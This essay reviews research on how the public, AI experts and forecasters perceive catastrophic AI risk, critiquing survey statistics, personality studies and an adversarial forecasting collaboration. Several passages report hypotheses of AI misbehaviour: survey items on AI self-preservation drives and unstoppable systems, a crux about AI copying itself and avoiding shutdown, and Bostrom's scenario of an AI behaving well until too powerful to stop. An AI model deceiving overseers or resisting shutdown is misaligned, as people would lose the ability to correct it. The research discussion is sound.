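Experts expected more of these developments to happen than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. All four gaps are statistically significant. The two groups still ranked the scenarios in much the same order, with correlations of 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value. Petrova (2026) reported the results for a general audience under the title *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, in which "radically" is too strong. Based on the test statistic that Brauner and colleagues report,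 being an expert accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variance in people's average risk ratings, partly because experts made up only a tenth of the combined sample. Even so, disagreement was far larger within each group than between the two groups.

Some of the 2 per cent may be due to differences between the groups other than knowledge of AI. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78 per cent of them were men. They also answered in English, while the public answered in German. Comparing the experts with members of the public of the same age and gender would give a better estimate of the effect of expertise.

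### The catastrophic scenarios

Compared with the public, experts thought AI was much less likely to turn on people but more likely to be used by criminals and armies.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood: public / experts | Personal risk: public / experts | Value: public / experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −43 / −81 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 / −47 | 39 / 23 | −43 / −78 |
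| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −46 / −51 |
| determines warfare | 24 / 40 | 66 / 72 | −51 / −45 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −66 / −92 |

Each person rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts and some 230 members of the public rated each statement. Individual likelihood ratings had a standard deviation of about 67 points, so an average of 25 of them has a standard error of roughly 67 ÷ √25 ≈ 13 points. The 56-point gap over the destruction of humanity is more than four times that size and almost certainly real. The 6- to 16-point gaps in risk ratings could each be due to chance.

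Still, the pattern fits what AI researchers told O'Donovan and colleagues. Malicious use was their most common main worry, and few named existential risk. The pattern also shows that the overall gap between public and expert perceptions of risk is a poor guide to their views on catastrophic risk, because much of that gap comes from ordinary uses. The public gave AI that flies aeroplanes a risk score of 37, for example, and the experts gave it −13. For AI that decides on medical treatments, the scores were 46 and 13.

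Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity or considering humans as a threat, but the averages they report, shown in the table, are more negative for the experts.

The risk scores are also strange because both groups rated the destruction of humanity below much milder scenarios. Experts gave it 31 for personal risk, compared with 70 for AI that independently writes news. The public gave it 42, compared with 67 for AI that supervises people's private lives. Presumably many respondents scored extinction low because they didn't expect it to happen. Someone who considers extinction the worst possible outcome but puts its chance at one in a million could sensibly call the risk low. Another person might rate only how bad it would be, and the scale doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of answer.

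The value question asked people to suppose that the development had come true, so disbelief doesn't explain the public's ratings. The most negative answer counted as −100. The end of humanity averaged −43, so at least 28 per cent of the people who rated it must have chosen a less negative answer, and probably far more did. Some may have clicked carelessly or misread the direction of the scale, and others may not have taken the statement literally. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed through the survey, but they also describe the answers as quick emotional evaluations.

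The experts' average ratings varied more across the 71 scenarios than the public's, which the researchers take as a sign that experts have a more nuanced view. But careless answers pull averages towards the middle, so the public's averages would also vary less if careless answers were more common among paid panel members. Averages of 25 people also vary more by chance than averages of 230.

### How much benefit makes up for a risk

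The study's main result concerns the way people combine risk and benefit into an overall judgement. For each person, the researchers averaged the ratings over that person's 15 scenarios, and then used a regression to predict average value from average risk and average benefit. On a scale from −1 to +1, the formulas were:

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

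When judging AI, the public gives risk about half the weight of benefit (a ratio of 0.51), and the experts give it about a third (0.31). A member of the public who sees 20 points more risk than another would need to see about 10 points more benefit to judge AI equally positively. For the same difference in risk, an expert would need to see only about 6 points more benefit.

Petrova says that experts put potential benefits ahead of hazards. So does the public, by a smaller margin.

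The researchers tested whether the groups weigh risk differently by adding a group variable to a regression on everyone. That only tests whether one group is more positive by a constant amount at the same levels of risk and benefit. Comparing the published weights is a more direct test. The weights on risk differ by 0.166, with a standard error of about 0.059, and a difference of 2.8 standard errors is unlikely to be chance. The weights on benefit are not clearly different. With only 119 experts, the ratio of their risk weight to their benefit weight could plausibly be anywhere from about a seventh to a half.

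Experts feel better about AI than the public does because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit in it. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit ratings into the public's formula gives a value of about 0, slightly more positive than the experts' actual −4. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives −20, the same as the public's actual score. Experts do give risk less weight, but this makes almost no difference because their formula also starts from a lower baseline.

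The ratio also depends on what the regression compares. The researchers reran it on the 71 scenarios, using each group's average ratings of each one.

| Regression compares | Group | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Ratio | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Public | −0.361 | 0.703 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| People | Experts | −0.195 | 0.623 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Scenarios | Public | −0.504 | 0.710 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
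| Scenarios | Experts | −0.483 | 0.795 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

When one scenario looks riskier than another, experts and the public mark it down by practically the same amount. The two groups differ only when people are compared with one another. An expert who sees a lot of risk in AI generally is not much more negative about it than a colleague who sees little, if both see the same benefit. The statement that experts give risk a third of the weight the public does is therefore true of differences between experts, but not of how they judge a particular use of AI.

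### Why risky things seem less useful

Among the public, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Alhakami and Slovic described this inverse relation for other technologies in 1994. It is rather puzzling because actual risk and benefit often go together, as in heart surgery, which people accept despite its danger because it is useful.

One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their general feeling about it. If they like a technology, it seems both useful and safe. Experiments by Slovic's group support this explanation. People who were told that a technology had large benefits also rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people want consistency, since it is uncomfortable to believe that something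 is both very good and very dangerous.

The correlation among experts was much weaker, at −0.30. They more often saw both high risk and high benefit, as did 41 per cent of AI scientists in the survey by Bao and colleagues. Knowing a technology well may make it easier to judge its risks and benefits separately.

Across scenarios, the correlation between risk and benefit was about −0.53 in both groups, but the researchers note that some of this could come from the choice of scenarios. A survey is unlikely to include AI developments that are neither risky nor useful, because they would be dull, and leaving them out can make risk and benefit look opposed even if they are unrelated. This can't explain the correlation across people, because each person's scenarios were drawn at random from the same list.

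The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit also limits how the trade-off can be used. A regression weight describes a change in risk with benefit held fixed, but someone who becomes more afraid of AI will probably also start to see it as less useful. The estimate that half a point of benefit offsets a point of risk comes from comparing different people at one time, so it doesn't predict how much good news would offset an alarming headline.

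### Sjöberg's criticism

Brauner and his team report in a companion paper covering only the German public, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that risk and benefit explain 96.4 per cent of the variance in value. Sjöberg objected that figures of this kind look impressive because averaging removes the disagreement between people. He estimated that the psychometric model explains only around 20 per cent of the variance in raw risk ratings.

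Averaging alone can produce a gap as large as that. Suppose a set of scales predicts the differences between hazards perfectly but says nothing about why people disagree over the same hazard. Then

R² = H ÷ (H + P/n)

where H is the variance between hazards, P is the variance between people who rate the same hazard, and n is the number of people in each average. If people vary four times as much as hazards do, single ratings (n = 1) give an R² of 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. Averages of 100 people give 1 ÷ 1.04, or 96 per cent. The scales are no better in the second case.

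Sjöberg thought that a person's attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risk and specific fears were better predictors of perceived risk on raw data. He estimated that they explained more than 30 per cent of the variance. But attitude to a technology is close to what Brauner and his colleagues call value, and it isn't surprising that people who dislike nuclear power say it is risky.

Defenders of the paradigm can reply that averages suit its original question of why people fear some hazards more than others. They can also point to the analyses of single participants, in which the classic factors predict perceived risk better than Sjöberg's figure would suggest. But those analyses are about how each person ranks hazards, and two people with the same ranking may still disagree about how dangerous the hazards are overall.

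The criticism clearly applies to the 81.8 per cent in the Basel Risk Norms, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they used aggregate data. The German study's R² of 0.82 is for differences between members of the public, but its regression predicts value, with risk as one of the predictors, so it can't explain why some people see more risk than others. Usefulness and value are also so close in meaning that they correlated at 0.87, and each person's score is an average over 15 scenarios, which removes much of the noise in single answers. Among experts, R² fell to 0.55, which suggests that the fit depends heavily on who answers.

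Michel and Siegrist found that perceived objectivity and risk explained 50 per cent of the variance between the average ratings of the 17 tasks. Measures of trust and confidence explained 25 per cent of the variance between people in how much AI involvement they wanted in objective tasks, and 6 per cent for writing songs and novels.

To explain disagreement about an AI catastrophe, researchers would need to ask the same people how much they dread one scenario, how new and controllable it seems, and, separately, how likely and how bad it would be. Brauner and his colleagues have published their data, so anyone can already examine how roughly 230 Germans rated "destroys humanity". That sample is large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.13 between ratings. With 25 experts, a correlation much below 0.4 could be due to chance.

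## Why AI experts and developers disagree with one another

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts his P(doom) at 99 per cent, and LeCun puts his below 0.01 per cent. Both know how neural networks work, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the main reason AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk. Researchers have therefore looked for other differences between worried and unworried experts, such as what they have read, how they picture future AI, what kind of argument convinces them and who pays them.

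### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, who study how to keep AI from causing harm.

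Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents were not asked for a probability, and no statement defined how large a catastrophe has to be, so the answers show attitudes to catastrophic risk rather than P(doom). AGI here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

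| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
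| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two world views among respondents, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents who thought of future AI as a tool without goals were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can simply switch off a misbehaving system, and they tended to want AGI sooner. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

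The two sets of beliefs overlap more than their names suggest. Field linked statements that correlated at 0.25 or more, but a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance, so many people could hold beliefs from both sets. At least a fifth of the experts must have done so, because 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, which adds up to 120 per cent. Holding both views is reasonable for someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks the people best known for warning about it exaggerate.

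The professional groups also disagreed relatively little about whether AI will be a tool or have goals of its own, the question that gives the two world views their names. Safety researchers and academics were 1.70 points apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, 1.64 on whether people can always turn AI off, and 1.32 on whether AGI is too far away to worry about. The gap was 0.52 points on whether AI will be a tool without goals and 0.36 on self-preservation. So these two groups seem to differ more about how soon advanced AI might arrive and whether people could turn it off than about whether it would have its own goals.

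All of this depends on very few people. Nine per cent of 111 is about ten safety researchers, and apparently even fewer rated the statements, because each of their averages is a whole number divided by seven (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example). In the same way, the other averages fit 14 people from industry and 55 academics. Answers to the statement that risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the 0.30-point gap between academics and industry has a standard error of

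1.19 × √(1/55 + 1/14) ≈ 0.36

and could easily be due to chance. The gap of 1.70 between academics and safety researchers is about three and a half standard errors, which is hard to put down to luck. But it is hardly a discovery that people who chose to work on AI safety think the risks are serious.

### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field also claims that experts' views on risk are related to what they have read. The survey asked how well respondents knew several terms from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Respondents who knew this term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

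Unfamiliarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in concern, although Field concludes that the relation between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong. With roughly a hundred respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4. Comparisons between people who knew a term well and everyone else are similarly uncertain. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest, a difference that would be unusual by chance. Of those who knew "instrumental convergence" well, 29 per cent expected AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

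The paper also understates how much experts knew. Its abstract states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better. About another 16 per cent knew a little about it. Field groups the remaining 63 per cent together, whether they had never heard of it or had heard only the name. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of the term, and probably more.

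Field infers that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, not because they reject its premises. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if worry came first, since people who start to worry about AI presumably read about the danger and pick up the vocabulary.

The sample itself could also have produced most of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study and to which Field belonged. Fellows in such a programme are likely to know the terms and to be worried, whatever the relation between the two among other experts. A small group that differs from everyone else on two measures creates a correlation of roughly

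r ≈ p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where p is the group's share of the sample and d₁ and d₂ are its distances from the rest, in standard deviations. Here p is about 0.09, and the safety researchers were about 1.5 standard deviations below the others in thinking the risks overstated. Field shows that they knew the terms better. If that gap was also 1.5 standard deviations, then r is 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.18 in size. So about seven people could account for most of the −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference at all among academics and engineers. Calculating the correlation again without the safety researchers would settle the matter quickly.

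The same survey could also support the reverse of Field's argument, that the most concerned respondents worry because they know less about how AI works. They were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the others. Airlie Hilliard and colleagues make a similar argument about the general public in *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), calling lack of education about AI one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk.

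Field included a small experiment, which is a better test. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage and then rated the statements again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the case for worrying about AI whose goals differ from ours. Another was computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid AI progress. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

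Agreement that risks are overstated fell slightly after the reading, but too little to distinguish from chance, and no passage clearly worked better than the others. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. The result is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could have detected only a large shift. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also falls well short of knowing the literature.

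Some written comments suggest that sceptics had their own reasons for doubt. One respondent objected that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics. Another wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Teaching these respondents the term "instrumental convergence" would not answer either objection.

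### Eight weeks of argument

In the summer of 2022, the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record of prediction) gave probabilities for various threats to humanity and tried at length to persuade one another. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high. Hilliard and colleagues take both figures as a sign that the threat is low, but many people would consider a 3 per cent chance of extinction alarming.

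To explain the gap, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify why. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

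They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI would therefore not count, although many definitions of existential risk include it.

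| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's forecasts fell modestly, and even that fall was only partly due to the discussions. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of those six attributed the change to politicians' and the public's growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

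Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. The institute takes this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. It is also the best evidence against a simple version of Field's explanation, because the sceptics still put the risk near one in a thousand after spending about two working weeks on the subject.

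The two groups also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change people's minds. For example, a concerned participant who starts at 25 per cent might see a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, she would lower her forecast to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, she would raise it to 29.7. These numbers are consistent because

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25

A person's forecast today should be the average of the forecasts they may hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. So if both sides agree on the chance of an event, they should expect the gap between them to be just as wide, on average, after they learn the outcome. Good cruxes are therefore rare, because both sides must care about the outcome and disagree about how likely it is.

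The best question the participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would reduce their disagreement about 2100 by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the sceptics look as if they would barely change their minds. In another of the institute's examples, a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent would move to 3.4 per cent after some alarming event. She would think the danger more than three times as likely, but would still be more than 20 points away from a concerned opponent at 25 per cent.

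### What the two sides expected

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected very capable AI. The median probability they gave to AI outperforming people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. Their disagreement therefore wasn't about whether such AI is possible, though some of the sceptics in Field's survey may doubt that it is.

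They disagreed about what happens next, and how fast. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The institute identifies four main disagreements:

- how long AI will take to far exceed people in all relevant abilities
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
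- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

When the institute asked about a thousand years instead of one lifetime, and about a wider set of bad outcomes, most of the gap disappeared. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of at least one of several disasters was 40 per cent, and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous is therefore partly about when disasters might happen and which outcomes count.

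The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is unlikely. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans appeared. Both assumptions are sensible, and eight weeks of discussion gave neither side a decisive reason to prefer the other's.

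They also differed over how much to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Suppose an argument depends on five claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, but if each claim has a 30 per cent chance, the result is about 0.2 per cent. People who disagree moderately about every step can end up more than a hundredfold apart, which is close to the gap between these two groups. Catastrophe could also come about in more than one way, in which case multiplying along a single path gives too low a figure. Sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, and said that they would raise their estimates if that happened.

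The study is less informative about disagreement among AI experts. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists in a relevant field, whereas all the concerned participants were specialists. The concerned participants came to the study through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often treat AI as a leading threat. The comparison is largely between two communities with different habits of reasoning, so it cannot establish how a typical worried engineer differs from an unworried colleague.

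Community seems to matter. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks the more likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new information, but going along with friends would produce the same data.

People can also give very different probabilities and still largely agree on policy. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance.

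### AI scientists who see both risks and benefits

Both studies describe experts by how worried they are. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) also considered how much good their 2,352 AI scientists expected from the technology, and sorted the scientists and a sample of the American public into five profiles. The shares in the first two columns come from O'Donovan and colleagues. The last column comes from Bao's 2022 dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, which evidently uses the same survey of scientists.

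| Profile | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article | Scientists, 2022 dissertation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent: high risks, high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Ambiguous: middling on both | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% |
| Positive: low risks, high benefits | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% |
| Sceptical of AI: high risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% |
| Indifferent: low on both | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% |

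The "sceptical" scientists here doubt AI's benefits, unlike the sceptics in the forecasting study, who doubted its dangers. Their share more than halved between the dissertation and the article, while the share with middling views tripled. The scientists answered only once, in March and April 2022, so these changes presumably come from the statistical method and the choice of respondents to include. The analyst partly decides where the boundaries between profiles fall, although both versions put about 41 per cent of scientists in the ambivalent group.

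In the dissertation, AI scientists saw about as much risk as the public did but more benefit. Their average ratings of four risks on a seven-point scale were within 0.2 points of those from a 2020 public survey, while they rated every benefit higher. How much benefit a scientist saw in AI barely predicted how much risk that scientist saw, accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variance, so two AI scientists who disagree about the dangers may be equally enthusiastic about what AI can do.

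The four risks were growing inequality, some people having too much power, threats to personal liberty, and job losses. Any of these could become catastrophic if severe enough, but the survey measured how likely the scientists thought they were, not how severe they would be. It did not cover extinction, and the scientists answered before ChatGPT existed.

Bao also tried to predict which scientists saw more risk in AI. Together, the predictors explained 10.2 per cent of the variance. Values, such as political outlook and deference to scientists, contributed 4.6 percentage points, attention to the news 3.5, and professional background only 0.7. Bao entered professional background last, which may understate its contribution, but a scientist's discipline and the range of other fields they had worked with both seem to be weak predictors of how risky they find AI.

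### Who pays the expert

People often suspect that developers play down the danger because their income depends on building AI. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is consistent with this, since company researchers more often thought that the public worries too much. Almost none of them (0 per cent after rounding) named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2 per cent of those in universities, and their employers might prefer not to discuss AI's energy use.

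But they also named job losses slightly more often, an uncomfortable subject for the industry. Similar shares of researchers in companies and elsewhere agreed that most people don't understand the potential risks of AI. The industry respondents in Field's survey even disagreed more than academics or safety researchers with the statement that safety work slows progress and wastes time, though with 14 people this may mean nothing. If money made developers dismiss risks in general, the pattern would probably be more consistent.

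Financial and career interests can also push experts toward seeing more danger. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and a finding that catastrophe is very unlikely would not help their careers. AI companies may also gain from talk of danger, because a system that could threaten humanity sounds powerful and therefore worth paying for. These interests are a reason to examine the evidence from experts on both sides carefully, but they don't show which side is wrong.

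People's views on AI risk also affect where they choose to work. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to take a job building it, unless she believes she can make it safer from the inside. Developers would therefore seem less worried than safety researchers even if salaries never changed anyone's mind. To separate this effect from that of financial incentives, researchers could follow the same people as they move between universities and companies, or compare colleagues in similar jobs who own very different amounts of company stock.

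Professional identity may matter more than pay, but it is harder to measure. Field links the two world views to an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which starts from questions about what very advanced systems would be like. The forecasting study found a similar divide over theoretical arguments. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because both recruited many of their worried participants through communities already concerned about AI risk.

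### Closeness and certainty

A sociological finding that O'Donovan and colleagues cite offers another reason why experts differ. How certain people are about a technology varies with how close they are to it, a pattern that Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, called a "certainty trough". The people who produce knowledge about a technology know how messy the evidence is and are fairly uncertain about it. Those one step away, who rely on the results without seeing how colleagues obtained them, are the most confident. People far from the technology or hostile to it are also uncertain.

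Applied to AI, this would mean that the researchers who build and test the models have more doubts than the executives, investors and commentators who talk about them. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support this, because AI researchers' hopes and fears were much more varied than the public debate suggests. But varied views don't show that individual researchers are uncertain. Views would also vary if half the researchers were sure of disaster and the other half were sure of safety.

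Their survey also covered only researchers, so it can't show that people one step away are more certain. The public's answers don't help much either. Middling views of AI were much more common in the public sample that Bao and colleagues analysed than among scientists, but MacKenzie would expect people far from the technology to be unsure. Yampolskiy and LeCun are both close to the field and nearly certain of opposite conclusions. They may be exceptions, and experts with extreme views attract more attention than those who say they don't know.

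Working closely with AI can affect how worried people are, as well as how certain, for instance because developers see more of its failures first-hand. A proper test of certainty would ask people at different distances from the technology for a range as well as a single probability. An engineer who says "somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent" and an investor who says "between 4 and 6" might both give 5 per cent as their best guess, and only the ranges would show that the investor is more certain. O'Donovan and colleagues could make a rougher comparison from their existing data. Three-quarters of their researchers said their jobs mostly involve AI, and a fifth said somewhat. A quarter of the whole sample neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. If working closely with AI makes people less certain, that answer should be more common among researchers whose jobs mostly involve AI than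 among those who said somewhat.

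## Personality, politics and religion

The forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks finished with nearly the same probabilities they started with. One possible reason is that their estimates partly reflected personality, which changes very little in that time.

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five, a set of broad traits backed by decades of research in many cultures, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025):

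- extraversion (sociable, drawn to novelty)
- agreeableness (warm, cooperative, kind)
- conscientiousness (orderly, reliable)
- neuroticism (anxious, easily upset by stress)
- openness to experience (imaginative, intellectual, receptive to new ideas)

People normally score themselves by reading short descriptions, such as "anxious, easily upset", and saying how well each one fits. A thorough questionnaire can have dozens of items for each trait, but studies of AI often use very short ones. The Ten Item Personality Inventory has two per trait, so one misread item can change a person's score a lot. This noise weakens any correlation with risk ratings:

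observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trait score × reliability of risk score)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that isn't noise. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.30 shows up as about 0.18, and the variance explained falls from 9 to 3 per cent. Short scales are usually less reliable, so they tend to make personality look less important than it is.

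### Agreement that AI will take over the world

Guingrich and Graziano came close to measuring personality alongside catastrophic risk in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025). They recruited 402 Americans aged 18 to 65 through an online panel in June 2023. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

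The researchers call these p(doom) attitudes, but agreeing with a worry is different from estimating its probability, and respondents could take "AI is very bad" to refer to job losses.

The average p(doom) score was 3.40 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, according to OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a consultancy's summary and so a weaker source than the paper itself. It also gives average scores of 5.29 for AI's positive impact on society and 5.06 for its negative impact. If those figures are right, participants agreed almost as strongly that AI can harm society as that it can help, so "optimism" describes only part of their view. They answered three years before the autumn 2026 polls, in which about a third of Americans seemed seriously alarmed.

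Neuroticism and loneliness were linked to less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while agreeableness, self-esteem, social confidence and interest in technology were linked to more favourable ones. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. In a sample of 402, any correlation above about 0.10 is statistically significant, so a significant link could explain as little as 1 per cent of the variance.

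Neuroticism could produce all three correlations, because anxious people are more likely than others to be lonely and to have low self-esteem. The result for loneliness is still a little surprising, because one might expect lonely people to welcome machines that talk to them.

Guingrich and Graziano also randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes just before the survey, while the others went straight to the questions. OwnYourAI reports that the conversation made no significant difference to attitudes towards AI, although people who had just talked to a chatbot were less interested in talking to one again.

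If the two groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference between their averages was about a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment would probably have detected a shift of 0.3 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.1. Ten minutes of chat in 2023 also gave people little reason to change their minds about an AI takeover, since the chatbots presumably did nothing alarming.

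### The Dark Triad and deceptive AI

The Dark Triad consists of narcissism (self-importance), Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Researchers surveyed 325 people and related these traits to two kinds of risk perception.

For narrow AI, which does particular tasks, participants rated risks that worry the general public. For artificial general intelligence, they rated the plausibility and estimated the probability of scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which AI deceives people. In these scenarios, whether the AI does so depends on how intelligent it is. The probability estimates are closer to a P(doom) than what most personality studies measure, although an AI can deceive people without causing a catastrophe.

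Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how people rated the risks of narrow AI, even after the researchers accounted for the Big Five personality traits and for what the three dark traits have in common. For general AI, the dark traits were related to risk ratings among people who said they knew something about machine learning.

The difference may come from how hard the scenarios are to judge. Most people already have opinions about everyday uses of AI, and personality can influence those. Bostrom's argument is less familiar. He suggests that a weak AI with goals its makers would dislike has reason to behave well so that they don't shut it down, but might behave differently once it is too powerful to stop. Someone with no idea how engineers train AI may guess whether this could happen, and guesses don't correlate with personality. Someone who knows more can form a real opinion, which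 may then depend on how much deception they expect from others or consider normal themselves.

But the result could also be due to how the researchers divided the sample. A correlation can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is about equally strong in both. Knowledge of machine learning was also self-reported, and narcissistic people may be more likely to claim it.

### ChatGPT as a danger to humanity

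Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, examined whether people see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. The question concerns large-scale harm, but only from one product, and respondents were not asked for a probability. The first study included 472 Serbian adults with an average age of 25, nearly three-quarters of them women. The second compared 117 Serbs with 112 Germans.

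The researchers measured personality with HEXACO, a six-trait model that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility and has emotionality in place of neuroticism. They also measured right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for order, tradition and obedience to authority. The table gives standardised coefficients, so 0.2 means people one standard deviation higher on the predictor saw 0.2 standard deviations more danger. A dash means the final model had no direct link between the predictor and perceived danger.

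| Predictor of seeing ChatGPT as a danger | Serbian women, study 1 | Serbian men, study 1 | Serbs, study 2 | Germans, study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative attitude to AI in general | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Extraversion | −0.17 | 0.07 (not significant) | – | – |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.13 | 0.09 (not significant) | – | – |
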